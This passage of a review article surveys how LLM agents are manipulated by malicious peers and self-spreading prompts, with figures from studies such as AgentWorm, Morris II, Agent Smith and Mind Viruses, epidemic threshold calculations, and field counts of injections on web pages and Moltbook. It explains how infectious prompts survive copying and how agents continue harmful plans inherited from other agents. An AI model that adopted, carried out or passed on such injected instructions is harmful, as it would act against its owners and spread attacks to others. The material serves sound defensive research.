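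$$\frac{d}{dc}S(c,c)=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\right|_{a=t=c}+\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial t}\right|_{a=t=c}.$$

BAD-ACTS measures only the combined effect of a stronger attacker and a stronger target. If the attacker's improvement is large enough, attacks will succeed more often even when stronger targets resist better. Panfilov and colleagues found such opposite effects for jailbreaks. The rise in attack success from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 could therefore mean that GPT-4.1 is easier to manipulate, that it is better at manipulating others, or both.

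Two other tests in the same study partly separate these explanations. They replace the malicious peer with a fixed instruction, added to the user's request in one test and to a tool's output in the other, so the attacker's text is the same for every model tested.

| Model | Malicious peer using the same model | Fixed text in the user's request | Fixed text in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
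| Llama 70B | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

Moving from the smaller to the larger Llama model raised attack success by 14 percentage points with a malicious peer and by 12 with fixed text in the user's request. Most of a rise of that size can therefore be explained without a better attacker. With fixed text in a tool's output, the difference was only 3 points. These are different attacks, so subtracting one figure from another would not give the attacker's contribution. The larger model may also have succeeded more often because it was better at completing harmful actions rather than more willing to attempt them.

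Nöther and colleagues conclude that malicious agents are much more effective than fixed injections. This holds for the Llama models, but Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 showed almost no difference when the fixed text was in the user's request. The scoring also favors the malicious peer, because the researchers gave each agent in the team a turn as the attacker and counted a harmful action as achieved if any of them succeeded.

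The confound affects their defense results too. They added a guardian agent that read the other agents' messages and stopped the work if one seemed malicious. This reduced attack success by 63% for Mistral Nemo, 55% for the larger Llama, 30% for Command R and 27% for GPT-4.1. The guardian may have helped GPT-4.1 least because GPT-4.1 was worse at spotting malicious messages, or because it was better at disguising them when it was the attacker.

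### Peers that argue for a wrong answer

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoided the same-model confound by varying the two sides separately. A deciding agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then gave its own answer. Some peers had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the honest peers tried to answer correctly.

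The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy when three of the five peers were malicious. The deciding agent and the malicious peers used Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers used the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, BBQ, which asks questions that invite social stereotypes, and a test of choosing which of ten tools suits a request.

| Test and deciding agent | No malicious peers | Three 7B malicious peers | Three 14B malicious peers |
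|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 7B | 39.1% | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, 14B | 46.6% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| BBQ, 7B | 92.2% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| BBQ, 14B | 93.5% | 78.9% | 69.4% |
| Choosing a tool, 7B | 74.8% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Choosing a tool, 14B | 69.3% | 66.0% | 58.7% |

Stronger malicious peers did more damage in every row, but the benefit of a stronger deciding agent is less clear. Against three weaker peers, the 14B model was more accurate than the 7B model on MMLU-Pro and BBQ. On MMLU-Pro, both models lost 9.1 points, so the 14B model was more accurate only because it had started 7.5 points ahead. On BBQ, the 14B model lost less than the 7B model against weak peers but slightly more against strong ones.

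A fourth test, on whether a request needed a tool at all, had the opposite result. Against three 14B opponents, the 7B deciding agent was right 28.0% of the time and the 14B deciding agent only 8.8%. The question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done much better than either agent.

Results from the Gemma 3 family more strongly support the idea that capability helps against weaker opponents. On BBQ, the 12-billion-parameter model scored about 96% with no malicious peers, 92.5% against three malicious peers with 4 billion parameters, and 76.3% against three malicious copies of itself. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.3% against copies of itself and 33.2% against the larger model.

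A peer's persuasiveness depends on more than its general ability. On MMLU-Pro, the 14B Qwen model misled both Qwen deciding agents more than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is more capable. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more convincing.

Most deciding agents coped with one or two malicious peers out of five, but their accuracy fell sharply once three agreed. This is partly because the researchers told the deciding agent to base its answer on the other agents' responses and to combine their views into one conclusion. As in the malware experiment, going along with peers was part of the task. If the peers were honest and independent, three of them choosing the same answer from ten options would be good evidence for it.

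Reasoning helped on questions that included the evidence needed to answer them. The bias benchmark BBQ has such questions, and others where the correct response is that nobody can tell. Ko and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini against malicious peers running on GPT-4o. Facing a malicious majority of three, o4-mini was right on 88.4% of the questions about race with clear evidence, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4o. On the race questions without enough evidence to answer, o4-mini was right only 66.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o.

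A more capable model may respond more to the quality of an argument, even a false one, so its better understanding may also help an attacker. When a single malicious peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the 7B model's accuracy on BBQ fell by 3 to 4 points. The 14B model's accuracy fell by about 10 points on the questions with clear evidence but hardly changed on the others. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro but had little effect on the 7B model.

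### One hostile member in a debate

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran debates among three agents on mathematics and science questions. In some debates, they instructed one agent to commit to a plausible wrong answer and defend it confidently.

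The table below shows how often at least one honest agent had switched to a wrong answer by the end, counting only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first. In the middle column, the hostile agent uses the same model as the honest ones. In the last column, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b replaces one of the two honest agents.

| Honest agents and questions | No hostile agent | One hostile agent | Hostile agent, with gpt-oss-120b as an honest peer |
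|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

On mathematics, the hostile agent more than doubled the losses for Llama and barely changed them for GPT-4.1. The measure somewhat understates the damage, because debates with a hostile agent had only two honest agents who could go wrong, instead of three. The small change for GPT-4.1 combines two opposite effects. The hostile agent pulled some debates toward its wrong answer, but in others it kept GPT-4.1 from abandoning a correct one. On the science questions, where GPT-4.1 almost never abandoned a correct answer without a hostile agent present, the hostile agent clearly did harm.

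Because each hostile agent here used its victims' model, the comparison between Llama and GPT-4.1 has the same confound as BAD-ACTS. Another part of the study removes it by using gpt-oss-120b as the hostile agent against both models, on the same mathematics questions. After reading the first round of answers, Llama agents switched to a wrong answer in 40% of cases, up from 11% in debates among Llama agents alone. For GPT-4.1, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%. These switches include moves from one wrong answer to another, and Llama had more chances to make such moves because it was wrong more often. But Llama's final accuracy also fell, from 42% without the hostile agent to 22% with it.

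Against the same attacker, the model that was better at the task was much harder to mislead. The comparison included only two models, from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

An honest agent built on a different model helped in all three settings. Nilayam and colleagues attribute this to diversity. It could also be because the new agent was better at math, since Llama agents reached 71% accuracy when debating alongside an honest gpt-oss-120b. The losses in the last column also include the new agent's own answers, so they would fall if gpt-oss-120b simply changed its answers less often than the agent it replaced.

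### Sabotage in a team

Discussion can also weaken an attack. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents two exercises that psychologists use to study human groups. In each, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after an accident, on the Moon in one exercise and at sea in the other. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result. The teams performed only slightly worse.

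The researchers think discussion weakened the sabotage because the agents tended to compromise. Compromise also hurt teams that included an expert. Their rankings contained 59% to 82% more error than the expert's own, even after the researchers told them which member had the expert's information. The teams seem to have discounted unusual opinions whether they came from an expert or a saboteur. If so, their resistance had little to do with recognizing malice, and it would probably fail if most of the agents were saboteurs, as it did for Ko and colleagues' deciding agents.

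The explanation remains a hypothesis. The final ranking came from a majority vote, so a lone saboteur in a team of four had little direct power over it. In the sabotage tests, no honest member had expert information, so the team also had less good advice to lose. The agents ran only on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the tests don't show whether stronger models would dilute sabotage more or less. A stronger saboteur might also propose a bad but believable ranking instead of the worst one.

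### Do resistance to commands and resistance to persuasion rise together?

None of these experiments tested a series of increasingly capable models on both commands and arguments while keeping the attacker the same. BAD-ACTS comes closest, because its malicious agent tries to change opinions in the debate team and mostly tries to cause actions in the other four teams. Across the eight models tested, those that resisted one kind of manipulation tended to resist the other, with a correlation of about 0.7 between attack success in the debate team and average attack success in the other teams.

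That correlation could arise solely because each model was attacked by copies of itself. A model that is bad at manipulating others, or unlikely to try, will look resistant in every team. Qwen3 may be an example. A malicious peer succeeded in only 13% of the debate cases with Qwen3, the lowest rate of any model, and Nöther and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning. But a fixed instruction in the user's request succeeded in 41% of them, close to the 43% for Qwen2.5. Either Qwen3 was good at resisting arguments but not plain instructions, or it was a poor attacker. In the travel team, though, a malicious peer succeeded against Qwen3 in 95% of cases, the highest rate of any model.

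From GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, average attack success in the four action-based teams rose from 64% to 81%, while success in the debate fell slightly, from 57% to 52%. The fall could be chance, but the debate results show no sign of the increase seen in the other teams. Among the Llama models, attack success rose with model size in both settings.

In separate studies, GPT-4.1 was hard to argue out of a correct answer in mathematics, but five of the six wordings in the malware experiment worked on it when a peer passed on the command. The likely reason is that greater ability directly helps a model redo a calculation and reject a false answer, whereas judging whether a peer may ask it to run a program depends more on its training and assigned role.

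False reports combine the two problems because the agent has to judge a claim before it acts. The coordinators that Triedman and colleagues studied could have questioned the error report, but the stronger one usually acted on it more often. Stronger models may also act more often on the calendar agent's false report of a signed contract. A better reasoner gains little from thinking harder about that message unless it also checks the contract.

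## Prompts that spread from agent to agent

In most experiments so far, the attack spread no further than the first agent that fell for it or that agent's system. A self-spreading prompt, also called an infectious prompt, is an injected instruction that also makes the agent pass it on to other agents. If the marketing email contained one, the assistant would hide the deadline message and repeat the instruction in its next message to the calendar agent. The calendar agent might then send it to the agents of everyone invited to a meeting. The total damage depends on whether each infected agent infects, on average, more or fewer than one other agent.

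### Adoption, copying and transmission

An agent spreads a prompt only if it adopts the instruction, copies it accurately enough to work on the next reader, and sends the copy to another agent. For an affected agent in contact with *n* others, the expected number of new infections is

$$R=n\times t\times f\times a,$$

where *t* is the chance that it sends a copy to any one of them, *f* is the chance that the copy still works, and *a* is the chance that the recipient adopts a working copy.

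Greater capability may raise or lower *a*, for the reasons that divide optimists and pessimists. But copying and sending are ordinary tasks, which stronger models usually do better. As an invented example, suppose the old model adopts 50% of working copies and 60% of the copies it makes work, while the new model adopts only 40% but 90% of its copies work. If both always send a copy, the chance of infection per contact rises from 30% to 36%. With five contacts, each affected agent infects 1.8 others on average instead of 1.5, even though the new model is harder to take over. Resistance to a single injection therefore isn't enough to predict how far a prompt will spread.

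### Why GPT-4o "ignored" more attacks but caught more infections

In an early study, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) report results that seem to conflict on whether stronger models resist self-spreading attacks better. They tested agents that worked in a line, with the first reading an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refining its output. The attacks succeeded more often when the agents ran on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet Lee and Tiwari also report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of these attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, and conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognizing and resisting them.

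The two percentages are probably shares of the failed attacks, because they come from a chart of the reasons why attacks failed, although the paper's text describes them as shares of all attacks. The paper's tests of defenses also support this reading, provided they used GPT-4o. Several defenses let nearly all attacks through, but if GPT-4o had ignored 66% of all attacks, at most 34% could have succeeded.

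The totals below are invented, and only the percentages in the third row come from the study.

| Outcome of 1,000 attacks | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 800 | 500 |
| Failed | 200 | 500 |
| Failed because the model ignored the attack | 132 (66% of failures) | 45 (9% of failures) |
| Failed for another reason | 68 | 455 |

GPT-4o is infected more often here, and it also ignores a larger share of the attacks that fail. It ignores more attacks in total in this example, but that depends on the invented totals. If only 50 attacks on GPT-4o had failed, it would have ignored 33 of them, fewer than GPT-3.5's 45. The published percentages therefore aren't enough to conclude that GPT-4o recognized more attacks.

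They do support another of the paper's claims, that a stronger model is more dangerous once an attacker has taken it over. In the example, 92% of the attacks that GPT-4o didn't ignore succeeded (800 of 868), compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 (500 of 955). Other totals would give the same ranking. If GPT-4o stops fewer attacks overall, and ignores a larger share of those it stops, then a larger share of the attacks it doesn't ignore must succeed. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, produced an error or copied the instruction incompletely.

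The evidence covers two models from one developer, and agents that didn't ignore an attack may not have adopted it. "More dangerous" here means only that GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task more reliably.

Stealing data required several agents to cooperate. With more than three agents, all able to read the full message history, an attack that didn't copy itself did better than a self-spreading one. Lee and Tiwari suggest this was because each agent in a self-spreading attack also had to reproduce the whole instruction, and could make a mistake in doing so. But when agents could see only part of the history, attacks that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

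### When software makes the copies

Some systems store and forward material unchanged, so a malicious prompt can spread without the model having to copy it. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chat in random pairs about images. In each chat, one agent picks an image from its memory and shows it to the other, which stores it. The researchers altered an image so that agents would tend to pick it and would produce harmful text when they saw it. In the largest simulation, they gave it to 1,024 of a million agents, and nearly all the agents were producing the harmful text within about 30 rounds.

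Most of these agents used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. To check the effect of size, Gu and colleagues gave 574 harmful strings directly to the 7-billion and 13-billion versions, and both behaved acceptably at least 95% of the time. Their similar refusal rates are weak evidence of how far the image would spread, because the attacker designs it using the model's internal workings. An infectious image also spread among agents running on InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model, and through a population split evenly between InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

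An injected prompt can also survive many copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a test of Morris II, an experimental self-spreading prompt for email assistants. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, the rate at which the prompt both copied itself and carried out its task stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the loss was the same at every hop, the prompt still succeeded about 98% of the time per hop with Gemini (0.978²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the more resistant models in Chen and colleagues' test of ordinary injections, so a model that is fairly hard to take over can still copy a self-spreading prompt very reliably.

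### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested self-spreading prompts on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that keep files between sessions and exchange messages. They ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines, 450 for each of five models. A trial succeeded if the new agent kept the instruction, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and passed the instruction on. The infected agent could make up to three attempts.

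| Model | Kept the instruction | Carried out the task | Passed it on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The most vulnerable model was about twice as vulnerable as the least. The test included no closed frontier models and no two models of different sizes from the same family, so it can't show how resistance changes with capability. The results do suggest that some of the remaining protection comes from incompetence. When attacks on MiniMax and DeepSeek failed, it was usually because of a mechanical problem with the model's output rather than a refusal. A more capable model would probably have fewer such problems.

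Some agents passed the prompt on without carrying out the attacker's task, and Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. Kimi carried out the task in 48% of trials but passed the prompt on in 55%. In a further test with four of the models, the researchers blocked the commands that the attacker's task needed. The overall success rate was then zero, but agents still passed the prompt on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. Judged only by overall success, the block would have looked like a perfect defense. In some of Gu and colleagues' failed attacks, the image also kept spreading even though the agents that held it had stopped producing the exact harmful text.

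Instructions spread further when agents shared them through a link or an installable add-on, which kept the wording intact, than when agents had to rewrite them in their own messages. In tests that stopped at five hops, chains averaged 4.1 hops with links, 4.8 with add-ons, and 3.0 with rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that rewritten instructions became vaguer and less commanding with each hop.

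### The threshold for an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of new infections per affected agent by multiplying its number of contacts by the success rate. With five contacts, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi. The spread dies out if this number is below 1, but if it is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last, at least until agents run out of uninfected contacts. With five contacts, the number exceeds 1 when the success rate is above 20%.

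That line applies only if an agent makes five contacts in total while it is affected. In *AgentWorm*, the five contacts recur in every cycle of interaction. If nobody ever cleaned up an affected agent, even a success rate of 1% would eventually infect everyone it could reach. The researchers therefore assume that owners clean up a fraction γ of the affected agents in each cycle, and that these agents can be infected again. With *k* contacts per cycle and success rate *s*, their model implies that the infection persists if

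$$ks>\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With five contacts per cycle, a prompt keeps spreading only if its success rate is above about 1% when owners clean up 5% of affected agents per cycle, or above 20% when they clean up half.

The table applies both versions to several success rates. The third column uses the standard epidemic equation $z=1-e^{-Rz}$, where *z* is the share of a large population that a prompt eventually reaches if contacts are random and the outbreak doesn't die out early. The last two columns use the formula from *AgentWorm* for the share of agents infected at any time once the infection level is steady.

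| Success rate per contact | New infections from five contacts | Eventually infected, five contacts in total | Infected at any time, 5% cleaned up per cycle | Infected at any time, 50% cleaned up per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 4.2 | 98% | 97% | 58% |
| 40% | 2.0 | 80% | 95% | 37% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 37% | 94% | 15% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

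Moving every agent from MiniMax to Kimi would cut the attack success rate by more than half, but with slow cleanup the share of infected agents would fall only from 97% to 95%. A success rate of 10% would look respectable in many single-agent tests, but here it would leave 87% of agents infected. A small improvement can matter far more when the success rate is already close to the threshold. Lowering it from 25% to 20% ends the outbreak in two of the three versions.

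Retries can also make an attack spread further. On the first attempt, attacks on Kimi succeeded 22% of the time. If each infected agent contacts five others, that rate gives 1.1 new infections per infected agent, and the attack would eventually reach about 18% of agents. With up to three attempts, the success rate was 40%, and the attack would reach 80% of agents.

These figures are projections, and the real numbers would probably be lower. Zhang and colleagues point out that real channels are full of other messages, people may notice odd requests, and some owners change the default settings. However, their success rate leaves out agents that pass the prompt on without executing it. By that measure, Kimi's figure is 55%, or 2.75 new infections.

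Agent Smith's threshold follows from the same reasoning. An agent can pass on the image only when it is the one asking questions, which is half the time, so the image dies out if the chance of infecting a partner is at most twice the chance of recovering in a round. Gu and colleagues also calculate that if every exposure succeeded and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

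The number of agents a message reaches can matter more than the choice of model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) combines published injection success rates for current frontier models with the layouts of simulated financial markets. In one market, every trading agent reads every post on a shared forum. Even with the most resistant model in the comparison, the forum passes the threshold once it has more than ten agents. A tenfold increase in readers would cancel out a tenfold drop in the injection success rate.

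### How better copying lengthens chains

Suppose each affected agent hands work to just one other, as in a production line. If every hop succeeds with probability *s*, the expected number of successful hops before the chain breaks is

$$\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

*AgentWorm* reports a success rate per hop of 74% for rewritten text, 86% for links and 96% for add-ons. At these rates, chains with no length limit would average about 3, 6 and 24 hops. A model that rewrote messages without losing their meaning could therefore turn a short chain into a long one, even if agents were no more likely to adopt the instruction.

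Agents usually summarize and rephrase messages instead of forwarding them word for word. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) identify the resulting loss of meaning as the bottleneck for text that spreads between agents. They also report that attackers can optimize text in advance to survive summarizing, and that such text passed through three hops between different agent frameworks. Attackers can therefore partly make up for a model's poor copying, or avoid it by sharing a link.

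*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) went further and left the model little to copy. It simulated assistants that belong to different people and never talk to each other, but read and write documents that their owners exchange. When the assistants had to reproduce the attack from memory, it degraded with every hop. In the main experiments, they had to remember only the attacker's goal and a short instruction, and a service run by the attacker restored the full text. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of agents in the larger simulations, through chains of up to eight hops.

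Luna is a closed commercial model, so this result fills part of the gap that *AgentWorm* leaves. It is also the smallest GPT-5.6 variant, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. The researchers developed a separate attack for each model and put much more effort into some than others, so comparisons between the models are unreliable. Blocking the assistants' connections to outside services would remove the restoring step, and the attack would then depend on the models' own copying.

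### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Closed models did better in a test where the agents had to persuade one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them an idea and instructions to spread it. Another agent counted as infected if it advocated the idea in its own memory file at the end.

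The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be less susceptible to harmful ideas, but note that the models differ in other ways. Haiku resisted the idea as well as Sonnet did, despite being a lower-tier model, which fits an explanation based on the developer's training at least as well as one based on capability.

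Harmless ideas spread much more widely than harmful ones. Refusal training alone could produce this difference, as it can with single injections. Agents running on Haiku took up whale welfare and started a project on it, though their assigned job was writing code. DeepSeek was an exception in one test, on the welfare of AI systems, where it failed to write the idea into its memory, apparently because it wasn't capable enough.

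Agents adopted an idea more easily than they passed it on. When the first agent could reach only one other, which had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents ended up infected. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. In *AgentWorm*, written warnings worked less well. The most specific security instructions the researchers found in public use lowered the attack's success rate across four models from 65% to 37%. At that rate, an infected agent that contacted five others would still infect an average of 1.85 of them.

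### An epidemic model with different kinds of agents

An agent that almost never misbehaves by itself may still go along with a peer that does. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, built this difference into a more general epidemic model. In its simplest form, the number of new infections per affected agent is

$$\mathcal{R}_0=dq,$$

where *d* is the number of times the agent hands work to others before it recovers or somebody isolates it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the harmful plan. The rate at which agents first go wrong is a separate quantity. Lowering it makes outbreaks rarer, but doesn't make them smaller once they start.

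To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, each in three forms. In the first, the work was legitimate. In the second, the user directly asked for a harmful action. In the third, the agent took over from a predecessor that had planned the same harmful action and was about to carry it out.

| Model | Harm on legitimate work | Harm on direct request | Harm when continuing another agent's plan |
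|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models did more harm when they inherited the plan than when a user asked for it, although the difference for Qwen was a single task. GLM-5.3 went along with the plan in 11 tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash, presumably the lighter version, in 8, but that gap could easily be chance. If these rates were the model's *q*, an outbreak would need more than 2.5 hand-offs per affected agent at 40%, and barely more than one at 95%. However, the test covered only one hand-off and counted harmful actions rather than plans passed on. Wu and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly give an outbreak threshold.

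A low rate of harm could also mean inaction. When the researchers cut the predecessor's history short, DeepSeek did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it also never completed the work safely.

In the general version of the model, agents can run on different language models, and weaker ones can reduce the protection that a strong one gives. Suppose half the agents run on a resistant model that attacks infect 10% of the time and half on a cheaper one that they infect 45% of the time. Each agent contacts two of each kind. An infected agent then infects an average of 0.2 resistant agents and 0.9 cheaper ones, or 1.1 in total, so the prompt spreads. Either group on its own, with two contacts per agent, would be below the threshold of 1. These numbers are invented, but Matsuoka gives a similar worked example in which two groups that are each below 1 reach 1.092 together. A company that puts a strong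 model in charge of many cheap ones may therefore get much less protection than the strong model's own test scores suggest.

### Resistance that costs cooperation

In their 2025 study *Multi-agent security tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues coined the title phrase for the trade-off between resisting other agents and cooperating with them. Wu and colleagues summarize the study as finding that malicious instructions spread over several hops between agents, and that defenses that reduced the spread could also impair collaboration. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the same term for the trade-off in stronger monitoring and coordination controls, which reduce harmful behavior but make teams of agents slower and less effective.

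Like the risk of infection, the disruption from wrongly rejected requests can grow with the number of hand-offs. Suppose extra caution lowers the success rate of attacks from 40% to 15%. If each infected agent contacts five others, the average number it infects falls from 2.0 to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. But if the same caution makes agents wrongly reject 10% of legitimate requests, a job that needs five hand-offs gets through without a rejection only 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. A more capable model would help most if it could tell malicious requests from legitimate ones, because its developer could then reduce successful attacks without increasing wrongful rejections.

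Some defenses don't depend on the model's judgment. Lee and Tiwari found that labeling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced attack success by only 5%, but combining the label with a second kind of marking stopped every attack they tried. They wrote those attacks by hand, so an adaptive attacker might do better. In *AgentWorm*, running each agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated space that the system discards after the session, stopped the spread completely with all four models tested, including the most compliant.

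The sandbox presumably also discards changes that the owner wanted to keep. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could analyze had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted which commands the agent could run. One owner tried approving the agent's commands, complained that this took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and downgraded.

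## Injections found in deployed systems

In field studies, researchers examine instructions that website owners, scammers and other people's agents have published, whereas in laboratory tests they supply both the attack and the agent. Field studies show what agents encounter in practice, but rarely which backbone model read an instruction or what it did next.

### Injections on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A scan of 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections found 27,860 matches. A review then removed tutorials and articles that only quoted such phrases, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections.

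The researchers inferred the aims of all 15,387 injections from their wording. Some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or job candidate | 1,521 |
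| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections were defending their sites against automated readers. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator had placed about 81% of the injections, while people commenting on someone else's site had placed fewer than 2%. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases, so a model that had learned to ignore those templates would resist nearly everything in the collection.

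The count is a lower bound because the search could miss injections that use unfamiliar wording or other languages, appear in images, are behind a login, or are shown only to AI visitors.

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers. Most of the injections it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and it saw few of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Some attackers have a commercial motive. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

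### Replaying the injections on 13 models

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also tested whether the injections worked. The study had 13 models summarize 100 pages with different injections, with each page in four formats. All 5,200 responses were checked by hand.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Warned of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
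| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed commercial | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models were clearly the easiest to divert, but resistance did not keep improving with size. Large models followed 14 injections in 1,200 runs and medium models 12 in 2,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The closed group contained only two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, so its results are weak evidence about commercial models in general.

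Models followed injections more often when the page was in plain text (3.9%) than when it was in HTML (1.1%), a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it (1.1%), or the server's raw response (0.2%). HTML contains clues about where a passage came from, such as a tag that marks it as a comment or a style that makes it invisible. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

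Errors explain part of the gap. About 20% of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Counting only the runs that worked, models followed about 1.4% of injections in HTML, still well below the rate for plain text. Only 3.5% of the snapshot runs failed, so errors can't explain the low rate for snapshots. However, a snapshot may leave out some hidden text.

Plain text also gives the fairest comparison of model sizes, because fewer than 1% of those runs failed. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The larger models' advantage is therefore closer to threefold than to the sevenfold gap between small and medium models in the table.

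In six runs, a model warned of an injection and obeyed it anyway. For example, the model switched to German, as the planted text asked, while pointing out that the page contained suspicious instructions. Instructions about language or style are especially easy to obey by accident because they can shape the whole reply, including the warning. An agent that reports an attack may therefore still need a separate check on what it does next.

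### Agents that read other people's agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, exposes agents to far more injections than the ordinary web. Many of its members run on OpenClaw, the program that *AgentWorm* tested in the laboratory. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Moltbook's installation file tells an agent to download instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow them. The agent, which often has access to its owner's files and accounts, then reads and answers posts by strangers.

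Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from Moltbook's first three days. One account posted 60 of them, nearly all identical, asking for upvotes and followers. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and classifies 1.48% as explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to collect passwords. It classifies 18.28% as harmful, but that category includes insults and manipulative rhetoric. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted injections in about 10% of Moltbook posts and comments but only 0.5% on another agent platform, using keywords that also covered promotional material.

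None of these figures measures whether agents obey injections, but Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* comes closer. The researchers first tested posts privately on agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents largely ignored plain injections but responded to posts that read like ordinary discussions of agent software. The researchers then published posts in that style on Moltbook, encouraging agents to open a harmless link. Within a week, the link had received visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries.

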